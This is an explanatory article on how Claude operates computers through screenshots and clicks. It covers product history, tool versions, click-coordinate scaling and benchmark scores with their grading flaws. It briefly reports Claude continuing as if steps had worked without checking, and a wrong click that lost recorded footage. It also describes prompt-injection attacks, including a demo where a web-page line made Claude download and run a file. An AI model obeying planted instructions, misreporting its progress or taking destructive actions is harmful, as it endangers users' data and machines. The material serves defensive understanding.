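# Claude's computer use, from the October 2024 developer beta to desktop control in Claude Cowork

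## How an AI model operates a computer, and the Claude products that let it

Computer use is the ability of an AI model to operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Anthropic added it to Claude, its family of AI models, in October 2024. At first only software developers could try it, and they had to supply both the computer and the program that connected Claude to it. In March 2026 Anthropic extended it to paying subscribers, who could let Claude use their Macs. Between the two releases, the company also launched a browser extension and an assistant for office work, which let Claude do some of the same things by other means.

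A model like Claude takes in text and images and produces text. It can explain how to rename a file, but to rename one, or do anything else on a computer, it needs a second program that reads its replies as commands and carries them out. What Claude can do, and what it can break, depends a good deal on the machine where those commands run.

### Screenshot, action, screenshot

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, uses the example of saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The developer's program sends Claude the request and the available actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and taking a screenshot. Claude requests a screenshot, which the program takes and sends back. Claude then replies that it will open the web browser and attaches a command to left-click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The program moves the pointer there,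 clicks, and returns a new screenshot, which should show a browser window. Claude responds with its next command, and the cycle repeats until Claude replies with only text, which the program treats as the end of the task. Anthropic calls this cycle the "agent loop", an agent being a model that works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one.

The hard part of operating a computer was clicking in the right place. Anthropic explained in *Developing a computer use model*, a post that accompanied the first release, that Claude counts pixels across and down the screenshot to work out where to move the cursor, and that it had to be trained to count them accurately. The programmer Willison (2024) noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, published on the day of the release, that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably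 give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot. A model needs those coordinates to click a button, even if it can already describe the button well.

The loop has some built-in weaknesses. Claude receives screenshots rather than video, so it can miss anything that appears and disappears between them, such as a notification. Anthropic compared this to a flipbook. The loop is also slow, because each new screenshot requires another exchange between the program and the model. A version of the tool dated August 2026 avoids some of these exchanges by letting Claude put several actions in one reply, such as a click, a typed phrase and a screenshot. The program must then run them in order and stop at the first failure, because typed text goes wherever the preceding click put the cursor. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes continues as if a step had worked without checking, and suggests that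 developers instruct it to take a screenshot after every step and evaluate the result before moving on.

### One Slack message, found two ways

Claude can also exchange data with some services without using the screen. It does this through a connector, a direct software link to a service such as Gmail or the workplace chat program Slack. For example, Claude could use the Slack connector to find the message in which a user's colleague gave the date of the office move.

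With the Slack connector, Claude sends Slack a search for "office move" and receives the matching messages as text. It reads them and reports the date. The search can cover channels, direct messages and files, according to Anthropic's Slack documentation.

Through the screen, the same task takes about a dozen steps. Claude requests a screenshot, finds the Slack icon and clicks it. It checks the next screenshot to see whether the window has opened, clicks the search box, types the phrase and presses Return. Another screenshot shows a list of results, with only the first few words of each message visible. Claude clicks a likely one, scrolls up to read the earlier messages, finds that it concerns last year's move, and goes back. At any point a pop-up may cover the search box, or Claude may click the channel next to the right one. According to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, an Anthropic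 help page for subscribers that also uses Slack as its example, the connector takes seconds, while the screen takes much longer and produces more errors. The page gives no error rates.

Screen control is still useful because someone has to build each connector, and many programs have none. Anthropic gives the example of a company's internal dashboard, or a specialised tool that only one team uses. Even a connector for a popular service can take a while to reach users. Anthropic announced its Slack connector in October 2025 but didn't open it to individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans until 26 January 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Claude and Slack* (2025). Claude can in principle use a program with windows and buttons right away, without a connector. This was Anthropic's original argument for computer use. Until then, developers had built special tools to suit the model,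 and Anthropic wanted a model that could use the software people already had. When a connector is available, Anthropic's subscriber products try it before using the screen.

Screenshots are also less private than connectors. A screenshot shows everything on the screen, such as a half-written email beside the Slack window, whereas a connector search returns only search results.

### An interface for developers, an app for subscribers

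Anthropic sells access to Claude in two forms, listed separately in its *Plans & pricing*. One is the API, the interface through which a developer's own program sends requests to Claude and receives its replies. Developers pay by volume, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of late 2024, cost $0.80 per million tokens of input and $4 per million of output, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The other form is the Claude app, which people use directly for a flat fee. The paid plans are Pro, Max and Ultra for individuals (before 30 October 2026 the name Max covered what are now Max and Ultra), and Team and Enterprise for organisations. A standard Team seat costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing, according to Aubard's *Claude peut cliquer dans les applications du salarié*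 (2026).

For computer use, the API and the app differ in who does the setup as well as in billing. A developer who uses the API chooses the machine Claude will operate, writes or adapts the program that carries out the clicks, and decides whether a person must confirm risky ones. Willison summed this up as "You provide the computer." Anthropic tells developers who build computer use into their own products to inform users of the risks and get their consent first. With the app, Anthropic has written the connecting program, and the subscriber turns on a setting. Claude then operates the subscriber's own computer, where they keep email, photographs and perhaps tax returns.

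Three of Anthropic's products for subscribers come up again and again in the history of computer use:

- Claude Code is an agent for programming, which Anthropic offered at first as a tool for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands.
- Claude in Chrome is an extension for Google's Chrome browser that lets Claude read web pages, click on them and move between them.
- Claude Cowork is an agent for office work in the Claude desktop app, where it can read, edit and create files in a folder that the user picks.

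Cowork grew out of Claude Code. Programmers had begun to use the coding agent for "almost everything else", according to Anthropic's *Cowork*, and the company wanted a version for people who do not program. Cowork has been harder to define since 16 September 2026, when Anthropic began merging it into ordinary conversations with Claude so that users no longer have to choose between the two.

### Hidden instructions, and what stands in their way

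Suppose a user asks Claude when the town library closes on Saturdays. The library's web page lists the hours, but a prankster has added a line below them telling AI assistants to change the desktop wallpaper to a picture of a goose. A human visitor would ignore the line. Claude receives it in a screenshot, in the same conversation as the user's question, and has to work out that only the question comes from the user. If Claude mistakes the line for the user's instruction, it will change the wallpaper.

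This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the model reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. The goose is harmless, but a line telling Claude to forward the user's mail would work in the same way. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic comparing the attack to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving up passwords. The instructions can be in a web page, an email, a shared document or an image. An agent that browses the web will eventually read text it cannot trust, and Anthropic describes every page it visits as a possible route for an attack. A successful injection against a chatbot that only answers questions mostly produces a bad answer, but an agent with a mouse and keyboard can carry out the hidden instructions.

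Anthropic trains its models to resist such instructions, but acknowledges in its developer guide that Claude in some circumstances follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's. Other protections therefore have to come from outside the model.

One of them is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach. A common kind is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and has its own files and desktop. If Claude had looked up the library's hours there, the goose would have appeared on the simulated desktop, and the user could have deleted the whole virtual machine. The sandbox would not have stopped Claude from obeying the line. It also doesn't protect what the user puts inside it. If Claude has logged in to an email account from the virtual machine, an attacker who misleads Claude can get at the email.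 Anthropic warns developers that logging Claude in to applications raises the risk from prompt injection.

The products differ in how much they isolate Claude from the user's computer. Anthropic tells developers to run computer use in a sandbox. When Cowork works on the user's own machine, it runs its code in a virtual machine, according to Anthropic's help page for organisations. Desktop control, introduced in March 2026, has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", according to Anthropic's help page. The same app can therefore run Claude's code in a virtual machine while Claude clicks on the real desktop.

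Safeguards are protections that Anthropic or a developer adds around the model, separate from its training. Examples include a scanner that checks incoming screenshots for signs of an injection and a prompt that asks the user before Claude opens a new application. Users can also list applications that Claude may never touch. Unlike training, safeguards can be missing. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn off the scanner, for example when no person is present to answer Claude's questions, and the model then has to rely on its training.

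Anthropic released most of these products as a "research preview" or a "beta". A research preview is a feature released early, with known weaknesses, so that Anthropic can learn from how people use it. *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), which announced desktop control, says that complex tasks sometimes need a second attempt and that the company wanted to find out where the feature "falls short". A beta is also unfinished, but Anthropic often uses the term for a later stage. Claude in Chrome moved from research preview to beta in November 2025, when Anthropic opened it to all Max subscribers, and desktop control has since made the same move. Anthropic doesn't use the terms strictly, though. The first computer use release, in 2024, was a public beta from the start, and the same announcement called it experimental.

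### Dates

Anthropic's *Release notes* give the dates for Claude in Chrome, Cowork and desktop control. PPC Land adds that the Chrome preview began with 1,000 Max subscribers. In March 2026, heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code* reported that desktop control worked only on Macs, with Windows to follow. The date for Windows support, 3 April, is less certain because it comes from an independent guide, Claude for Operators.

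In September 2026, Claude became able to work in background windows on a Mac while the user does something else, Android Authority reported in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026). Until then, it had taken over the pointer. Computer use was also extended to business plans, where it stays off until an organisation's owner turns it on. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans*, and Aubard give the same date for this extension.

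- 22 October 2024: computer use on the API, public beta
- 26 August 2025: Claude in Chrome, research preview
- 12 January 2026: Claude Cowork, research preview on Macs
- 23 March 2026: desktop control in Cowork and Claude Code, research preview on Macs
- 3 April 2026: desktop control on Windows
- September 2026: background operation on Macs
- 20 November 2026: desktop control on Team and Enterprise plans, beta

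## The October 2024 beta: developers supply the computer

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a public beta of computer use. Developers could use the beta through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. They had to supply both the machine Claude used and the program that operated it. Willison contrasted this with OpenAI's Code Interpreter, where OpenAI also hosts the machine that runs the model's code.

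Anthropic published a demonstration that spared developers most of this work. One command started a small Linux desktop inside a container, an isolated environment similar to a virtual machine but lighter. Willison ran it on his Mac the same day. A web page showed a chat panel beside the Linux desktop, so he could watch Claude work.

He asked Claude to go to his website and search for pelicans, and it succeeded on the first attempt. It also compiled and ran two short C programs, installed a video tool missing from the container, and counted records in his blog's database through a web page. It failed at a Sudoku, filling several squares with numbers that broke the rules. The compiling and installing probably involved little clicking, because Anthropic had also supplied tools for running terminal commands and editing text files.

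Asana, Canva, Cognition, DoorDash, Replit and The Browser Company had started earlier. Anthropic wrote that they were trying tasks that took dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of steps, but it described only Replit's project. Replit was using Claude to develop a feature that evaluates apps while its agent is still building them. Anthropic gave no success rates for the six companies and advised other developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

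### Trained on a calculator and a text editor

Anthropic had already taught Claude to interpret images and to reply with commands for other programs. To combine these skills, it trained the model on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor. For safety reasons, it gave the model no internet access during this training. Anthropic wrote that its researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude applied what it had learned to other software, and that the model would retry a task when it met an obstacle.

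Anthropic compared the difficulty of counting pixels to the trouble models have with questions that look trivial to people, such as how many As are in "banana".

The resulting model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks. This was poor, but it was the best available model at working from screenshots alone. In its research post, Anthropic listed dragging and zooming among the actions Claude could not yet attempt. In the launch announcement, it said more mildly that scrolling, dragging and zooming "present challenges". Claude could also miss brief notifications.

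Claude also made mistakes while Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the launch. In one session it clicked to stop a long-running screen recording and lost all the footage. In another it left a coding task and started looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic called these errors amusing, but the first destroyed somebody's work through a wrong click, with no attacker involved.

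Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, a technical document on the new models, describes two examples that Anthropic counted as successes. In the first, a user wanted Claude to copy a list of vendors from a spreadsheet into a web form. Claude read the form to see what information was required, noticed that the spreadsheet had no email addresses, looked up the first vendor in a search portal in another tab, and filled in the form one field at a time. Computer use is well suited to dull work like this, which involves three web pages with no connector between them.

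In the second example, a traveller in Buenos Aires asked for a coffee shop within three miles rated at least 4.5. According to Anthropic's caption, Claude marked cafés rated above 4.3 as favourites, "as instructed". Anthropic doesn't explain why the caption doesn't match the printed request.

### One click, step by step

Suppose a developer wants Claude to press the Submit button on an open form. The screen is 2560 by 1600 pixels, and the button is exactly in the middle.

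1. The developer's program sends Claude the request, "Submit the form", together with a tool definition. The definition gives the version of the tool, `computer_20241022`, and the size of the screenshots that Claude will receive, here 1280×800. It doesn't have to explain what a click is, because Anthropic built the list of actions into the model.
2. Anthropic's API adds instructions of its own. They tell Claude that it is operating a desktop, that programs may take time to open, and that it should click with the tip of the cursor in the centre of a button.
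3. Claude replies with a request for a screenshot and stops. The program captures the screen, shrinks the picture to 1280×800 and returns it, labelled with the identifier of Claude's request.
4. Claude finds the button in the picture and replies with an action, `left_click`, and a point, 640 pixels across and 400 down.
5. The program converts the point to the real screen and clicks there. Anthropic's demonstration did this with xdotool, a Linux utility that moves the mouse on command.
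6. The program takes another screenshot and sends it to Claude. If the picture shows a confirmation page, Claude can reply in plain text that it has submitted the form, and the loop ends.

In Anthropic's sample code, each request contains the whole conversation so far, including the old screenshots. A screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens by Anthropic's current estimate, so a task with hundreds of steps becomes expensive unless the developer removes old screenshots or has the API clear them. The sample code stops after ten rounds by default, in case Claude never ends the task.

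### Where the click lands

In step 5, the program has to multiply Claude's answer by the ratio between the real screen and the screenshot:

- across: 640 × 2560 / 1280 = 1280
- down: 400 × 1600 / 800 = 800

The pointer goes to (1280, 800), the middle of the screen. A program that skipped the conversion would click at (640, 400), halfway between the button and the top left corner. Its other clicks would also land too far up and to the left.

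Developers can't avoid this arithmetic by sending Claude the full screen, because the API limits the size of images. For Claude Opus 4.6 and its contemporaries, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the limits as 1568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. The full screen in this example has about 4.1 million. With the tool versions of that period, the API accepted such an image and shrank it without notice, in this case to about 1356×847.

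The developer had told Claude that the screen was 2560 pixels wide, but Claude would now see an image about half that width, with the button at roughly 678, 424. If Claude returned that point, the program would treat it as a position on the full screen and click far from the button. Anthropic calls this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. It recommends that developers shrink the screenshot themselves, so that they know the ratio. In October 2024 it advised them to send nothing larger than 1024×768 or 1280×800.

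Shrinking the screenshot can also make small targets hard to click. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840×2160 screen is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280×720 copy, and Claude may miss it even if the program does the conversion correctly. Anthropic suggests keyboard shortcuts for such targets, or larger buttons where the developer controls the software. It also tried cutting the screenshot into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over it, but neither helped consistently. Putting the written instruction before the screenshot in the request did help.

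On Macs with Retina displays, screenshots have twice as many pixels in each direction as the grid the system uses to place the pointer. If the 2560×1600 screenshot in the example came from such a Mac, the pointer would move on a 1280×800 grid, and the program should use Claude's coordinates (640, 400) unchanged.

### Four versions of the tool

Anthropic has revised the tool three times since the first release. The number in each version's name is a date.

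| Version | Models | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| `computer_20241022` | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshots, mouse movement, clicks, typing and key presses |
| `computer_20250124` | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models up to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Adds scrolling by a set amount, holding a key down, and pressing and releasing the mouse button separately |
| `computer_20251124` | Claude Opus 4.5 and later models | Adds an optional close-up of part of the screen |
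| `computer_toolset_20260801` | Claude Opus 4.8 and later models | Has 17 separate actions, allows several in one reply, and turns on close-ups by default |

The second version addressed some of the weaknesses that Anthropic had listed at launch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could scroll in a chosen direction by a chosen amount, which made scrolling more reliable. Anthropic told developers that Claude also handled spreadsheets better, because it could now control the mouse button more finely and hold down a key while selecting cells.

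The close-up in the third version helps with the tiny checkbox. Claude specifies a rectangle on the screen, and the program returns only that area at full resolution. Claude can then read a file name or line number that was illegible in the shrunken screenshot. It still gives click positions on the shrunken screenshot, so the program can use the same conversion.

The image limits depend on the model as well as the tool. From Opus 4.7 on, the longer side of a screenshot can have up to 2576 pixels. Anthropic also limits the area to 4,784 squares of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 3.75 million pixels. The 2560×1600 screen is within the length limit but exceeds the area limit, because it takes 92 squares across and 58 down, or 5,336 in all. A copy reduced to 2400×1500 takes 4,644 squares and fits. Developers still have to shrink its screenshots, but they lose much less detail than before.

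With the 2026 toolset, the API no longer shrinks oversized screenshots but rejects them with an error, so a developer learns of the mistake at once instead of having to work out why clicks keep missing. The toolset also takes its coordinates from the screenshots it receives, so a developer can't declare the wrong screen size.

The newer tool's definitions and instructions add about 4,500 tokens to each request, compared with roughly 1,150 to 1,180 for the 2024 version, according to figures in *Computer use*, Anthropic's March 2025 developer guide. A single reply may also now contain a whole sequence of actions that ends in a purchase. If developers want a person to approve risky steps, their program has to ask before each action rather than once per reply.

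Computer use has left beta on Anthropic's API and on Google Cloud, but Amazon Bedrock still offers only the earlier beta versions. Even for the current toolset, Anthropic advises against tasks that need perfect precision and warns that complicated spreadsheet work may take several attempts.

### Protections in 2024

Before the release, Anthropic had testers look for ways to abuse computer use. They found four: creating accounts in bulk, spreading content in bulk, getting around age checks, and abusive form filling. Anthropic judged none of these risks imminent, partly because Claude was still much less reliable than a person. It failed at most of its tasks, so it was of little use to a spammer.

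Anthropic built classifiers, programs that sort activity into categories, to detect when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. Because the US presidential election was two weeks away, it also monitored requests for election-related activity and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude still has only a limited ability to create accounts or share content on social platforms.

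Against prompt injection, Anthropic had trained the model on examples of attacks, and it gave developers four pieces of advice:

- Run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine or container.
- Keep sensitive data, such as login details, away from it.
- Restrict its internet access to an allowlist, a list of approved sites.
- Have a person confirm decisions with real consequences, such as payments or agreeing to terms of service.

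A developer could ignore all four. The API sent commands to whatever machine the developer had connected, and the tool definition did not require that machine to be virtual. By March 2025 Anthropic was also scanning screenshots for hidden instructions and having Claude ask the user before continuing.

Outsiders had little information about how well the classifiers worked. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI agents, lists the controls and guardrails as "Unknown" and customer restrictions as "None". Anthropic had announced that the classifiers existed but had not published what they blocked or how often they were right. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and the independent evaluator METR did test the model before its release. According to the index, their tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and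 the effectiveness of safeguards. They reported results but took no position on whether Anthropic should release the model.

### The case for releasing early

Anthropic defended the timing by citing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections for models that could do more damage and sorts those protections into AI Safety Levels. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only Level 2, and Anthropic concluded that computer use did not change this. It thought computer use made it easier for Claude to apply its existing skills and added few new ones.

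The company went through three kinds of catastrophic risk to support this:

- **Weapons.** A model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry or nuclear materials doesn't acquire it by learning to click.
- **Cyberattacks.** Existing tools could already do most of what Claude could do with a mouse. It might help beginners to run attack programs, but Anthropic thought that people who needed such help would lack the knowledge for an extreme attack.
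- **Autonomy.** Here Anthropic was worried about models with advanced software engineering skills. It tested those skills directly, and did not think that a model needed screen control to acquire them.

Anthropic therefore argued for releasing computer use early. It expected later models to need Level 3 or Level 4 safeguards, and thought computer use might make their risks worse. An early release would let it find problems while mistakes would do less harm, rather than adding an untried ability to a much more dangerous model later.

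On the day of the release, the news site Sherwood News' *Anthropic’s new Claude AI can control your computer* described Anthropic as defending its decision to release the tool before it fully understood how people could misuse it. The article also pointed out that Anthropic had kept the model off the internet during training for safety reasons, but the beta version could go online. A training run and a developer's container are different settings, so the contrast is less damning than it looks. Still, Anthropic had not trained Claude's new screen skills on the live web, where many developers would use them.

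Security specialists worried about a more immediate risk. Rachel Tobac, the head of SocialProof Security, warned that attackers could use the tool to automate getting a machine to visit a website and download malware or give up secrets. She said this could let them hack more machines in less time, according to The Stack's *Let Anthropic take the wheel*. The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon showed that part of this was easy. He put a line on a web page asking the computer to download a file and launch it, and Claude did both, as Willison reported in an update to his post.

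The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a middle view in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* (2024). He found Anthropic's position reasonable because a sufficiently advanced model would be able to use computers anyway, and people needed to prepare for that. He thought many of them would not believe an AI could do something until they saw it done. But as a possible user, he was "terrified of prompt injection".

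Anthropic's argument is strongest on catastrophic risk, which the safety levels measure, and weaker against Tobac's objection. A Level 2 model can still download malware or leak a password, harming the person whose computer it is using. Anthropic acknowledged that such present-day harms were its main concerns about computer use. It responded with classifiers, training against prompt injection and advice to developers, but Rehberger's test showed that at least the training could fail against a very simple attack. The beta kept this risk smaller than it might have been because its users were developers who had been warned and could use a container.

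Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was one of the more dangerous models Anthropic had anticipated, and it shipped under Level 3 protections. By then developers had been working with computer use for more than fifteen months, and Anthropic was on its third version of the tool. The company had feared in 2024 that it would first introduce computer use in a model of that class, and it avoided doing so.

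## OSWorld: from 14.9% to above 70% on short desktop tasks

In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld, the usual test of how well AI models operate a computer. By February 2026, Claude was scoring almost 73%. Most of that rise reflects better models, but the test also changed during that period, and its tasks are short.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled the 369 tasks in *OSWorld* from forums, tutorials and their own ideas. The tasks use real programs on a Linux desktop, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. One task is to turn a video the right way up. About three quarters of the tasks involve a single program, and the rest need several.

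For comparison, computer science students who had not used the programs before tried every task. They completed 72.36% of them, taking a median of 112 seconds per task. They completed 85% of the tasks that took less than a minute, but only half of those that took more than three minutes.

The AI models of early 2024 did far worse. The best scored 12.24% when given a text description of the buttons and menus on the screen. With screenshots alone, no model scored above 5.80%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2.42%. Claude 3 Opus often planned the task well but got the details wrong. For example, it treated a double-click as a way to select a file rather than open it, and mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C.

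### Deleting Amazon's cookies

In one task, a user wants help "getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The model has to work out that they mean cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser to recognise a returning visitor.

The test software restores a virtual machine to a saved state, opens whatever the task needs, and sends the model the request. The model then works in the usual loop of screenshots and actions. For example, it might open Chrome's settings, find the list of sites that have stored data, search it for "amazon" and delete the entries. The attempt ends when the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

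A script then copies Chrome's cookies out of the virtual machine, and the model passes if none of them are Amazon's. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions for the tasks. For a spreadsheet, the script may compare the saved file with a correct copy. Some scripts give partial credit. In 30 tasks the user asks for something impossible, such as a feature that no longer exists, and the model passes by saying it can't be done.

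Since the script checks only the result, the model can take any route it likes, but the script can miss damage done along the way. A model that deleted every cookie in the browser would remove Amazon's too, but the user would have to log in again everywhere else. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their scripts do little to check for such unnecessary harm.

### The scores

Anthropic reports many of its test results in system cards, technical documents that accompany its models. Its *System Card* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4.5, and its *System Card* (2026) covers Opus 4.6 and repeats Sonnet 4.5's score. For two earlier models, the scores below come from outside tests on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. One score is from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, and the other is from *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains OSWorld.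 *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the publicly reported score of Sonnet 4.6.

A dash stands for a step limit that the source does not give.

| Model | Released | Score | Step limit | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 14.9% | – | OSWorld | Anthropic |
| The same, with more steps | October 2024 | 22.0% | – | OSWorld | Anthropic |
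| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 35.6% | 100 | OSWorld-Verified | Yutori |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 43.9% | – | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 61.4% | – | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 66.3% | 100 | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.7% | 100 | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.5% | – | OSWorld-Verified | Wei and colleagues |

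Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5%.

The two February 2026 models scored about the same as the students, but this is weak evidence that Claude had caught up with people. The students took the original test, and some of their failures were probably caused by faulty tasks that XLANG Lab has since repaired. They were also new to the software, and somebody who edits images in GIMP every week would presumably do better. When Anthropic announced Sonnet 4.6, it wrote that the model still lagged behind the most skilled people, although early users had seen "human-level capability" in tasks such as navigating a complex spreadsheet. It gave no figures for those users' results.

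### What changed besides the models

XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, after about ten people spent two months working through more than 300 reported problems. Many had little to do with a model's skill. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. The instructions for one task were to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, but they didn't specify what to do with the empty line between them. The repaired test accepts either choice. XLANG Lab had also classed some tasks as impossible that a model could do, for example by installing an extension to change the background of VS Code, a code editor. Repairs like these can raise a score without any change in the model.

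Anthropic used the original OSWorld for models before Sonnet 4.5 and OSWorld-Verified from then on. But it labeled the newer test just "OSWorld" in the system card for Opus 4.5, and also in the one for Opus 4.6 until it corrected that card on 6 February 2026.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld-Verified, found that XLANG Lab had revised roughly another 10% of the instructions since the test's release. XLANG Lab wrote that in July 2025 it had mostly repaired the checking scripts and reworded tasks only when necessary, but Epoch AI reports that most of the instructions changed then.

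Scores also depend on the step limit. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps, while Anthropic allowed both Opus models up to 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about seven points from extra steps alone, though Anthropic didn't give the number of steps in its announcement. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, went from 9.1% to 23.0% in XLANG Lab's tests as its step limit rose. But the benefit can level off. Yutori lists another model, OpenCUA-32B, at 34.1% with 50 steps and 34.8% with 100.

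Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 at the default "effort" setting, which affects how long a model thinks, and Opus 4.6 at the maximum. That difference may account for some of the 6.4-point gap between their scores.

There is a smaller discrepancy in the runner-up's October 2024 score, which Anthropic gave as 7.8% in the launch announcement and 7.7% in the accompanying research post. The difference is less than half a task on a 369-task test, and Claude's score was almost twice as high as either figure.

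Even on OSWorld-Verified alone, Claude's score doubled, from 35.6% with 3.7 Sonnet to 72.5% with Sonnet 4.6, released a year later. The earlier model already had 100 steps, so a tighter limit can't explain its lower score. The two results come from different testers, who may have connected the model to the desktop in different ways, but that alone is unlikely to have doubled the score.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from better use of the mouse. Epoch AI estimates that a model can complete about 15% of the tasks using only the terminal, and that in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. In a task that involved collecting contact details in a table, for example, Sonnet 4 installed a package for editing spreadsheets with code. Better programming could therefore account for part of the higher score. That helps a user who only wants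 a finished spreadsheet, but it helps less with a company's internal dashboard, where Claude may have no file to edit and have to click instead.

### Grading errors

A model can also complete a task correctly and be marked as failing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five tests had marked as failures. Two AI models judged each attempt from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the AI judges had disagreed.

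They concluded that 15.3% of the 150 verdicts were wrong. For OSWorld-Verified, 10 of 57 were wrong, or 17.5%. In eight of the ten, the agent had found a valid solution that the script rejected. In the other two, the task was flawed. One required the battery percentage from a virtual machine that had no battery information.

If Opus 4.6 had valid solutions rejected at the same rate, its true success rate would be about four points higher than 72.7%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and the agents in it may fail in different ways from Opus 4.6. The reviewers also found these judgements difficult, and the share of wrong verdicts among the 104 attempts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on who was judging.

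Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they can't say how often OSWorld passes a model that should have failed. Epoch AI found tasks where this could happen. In one, a user can't click on the right spreadsheet cell because the cells are too big, and asks the model to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so a model could shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10% and pass. Other scripts are too strict. In one task, a user asks for rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the script also requires noon pickup and return times, which the user never mentioned.

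Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors. These errors matter more as scores rise. Opus 4.8 falls short on only 16.5% of the test, and faulty tasks, rather than the model's mistakes, may account for a good part of that. At this level, a gain of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The most common fault in the attempts that really did fail was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 29.5% of them. In a test of office software, one agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Wrong clicks and other errors in carrying out a plan accounted for 13.9%. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had found misplaced clicks in more than 75% of failed attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4V. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Xie's team counted every attempt with a misplaced click, while Dong's team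 looked for the earliest decisive mistake. Still, the Dong team's result fits Anthropic's advice to developers to have Claude check a screenshot after every step.

### Lower scores on other tests

OSWorld's tasks have been public since 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to improve their models on them. Two newer tests give a better idea of how Claude does on unfamiliar tasks.

OpenComputer tests models on 1,000 tasks across 33 desktop programs. Wei and colleagues used AI agents to write the tasks and the scripts that check them. Sonnet 4.6 completed 64.4%, about eight points less than on OSWorld-Verified. Some drop was to be expected, since the researchers favoured harder tasks with several steps. GPT-5.4 fell by a similar amount, from 75.0% to 68.3%. Smaller models did much worse, with the open-weight Qwen-3.5-9B falling from 41.8% to 7.8%. Claude's OSWorld score predicted its OpenComputer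 score fairly well, which suggests that it had learned skills that apply beyond OSWorld.

Claude had more trouble with MyPCBench (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to resemble a particular person's computer. The user is Michael Scott, the office manager from the American television comedy *The Office*, who has 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food delivery orders. He is already logged in to 17 imitation websites, including a bank and an airline. One of the 184 tasks is to find out what he usually tips on food delivery. Another is to send a colleague a hundred dollars, but only after confirming that she is among his contacts.

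Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of these tasks and Sonnet 4.6 completed 39.1%, although the two models were only 0.2 points apart on OSWorld-Verified. Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the six models tested, and GPT-5.5 completed 29.3%.

Each task has between 3 and 13 requirements, and the model has to meet all of them to pass. With partial credit, Opus 4.6 scored 81.8%, which means many of its failures were near misses. An AI model did the grading, which may have introduced errors. Even so, the results show that Claude struggled on tasks that involved seven or more applications, where the success rate of Opus 4.6 fell to 36%. Such tasks are still short compared with those in XLANG Lab's newer and harder test, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

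### What Anthropic has said about the causes

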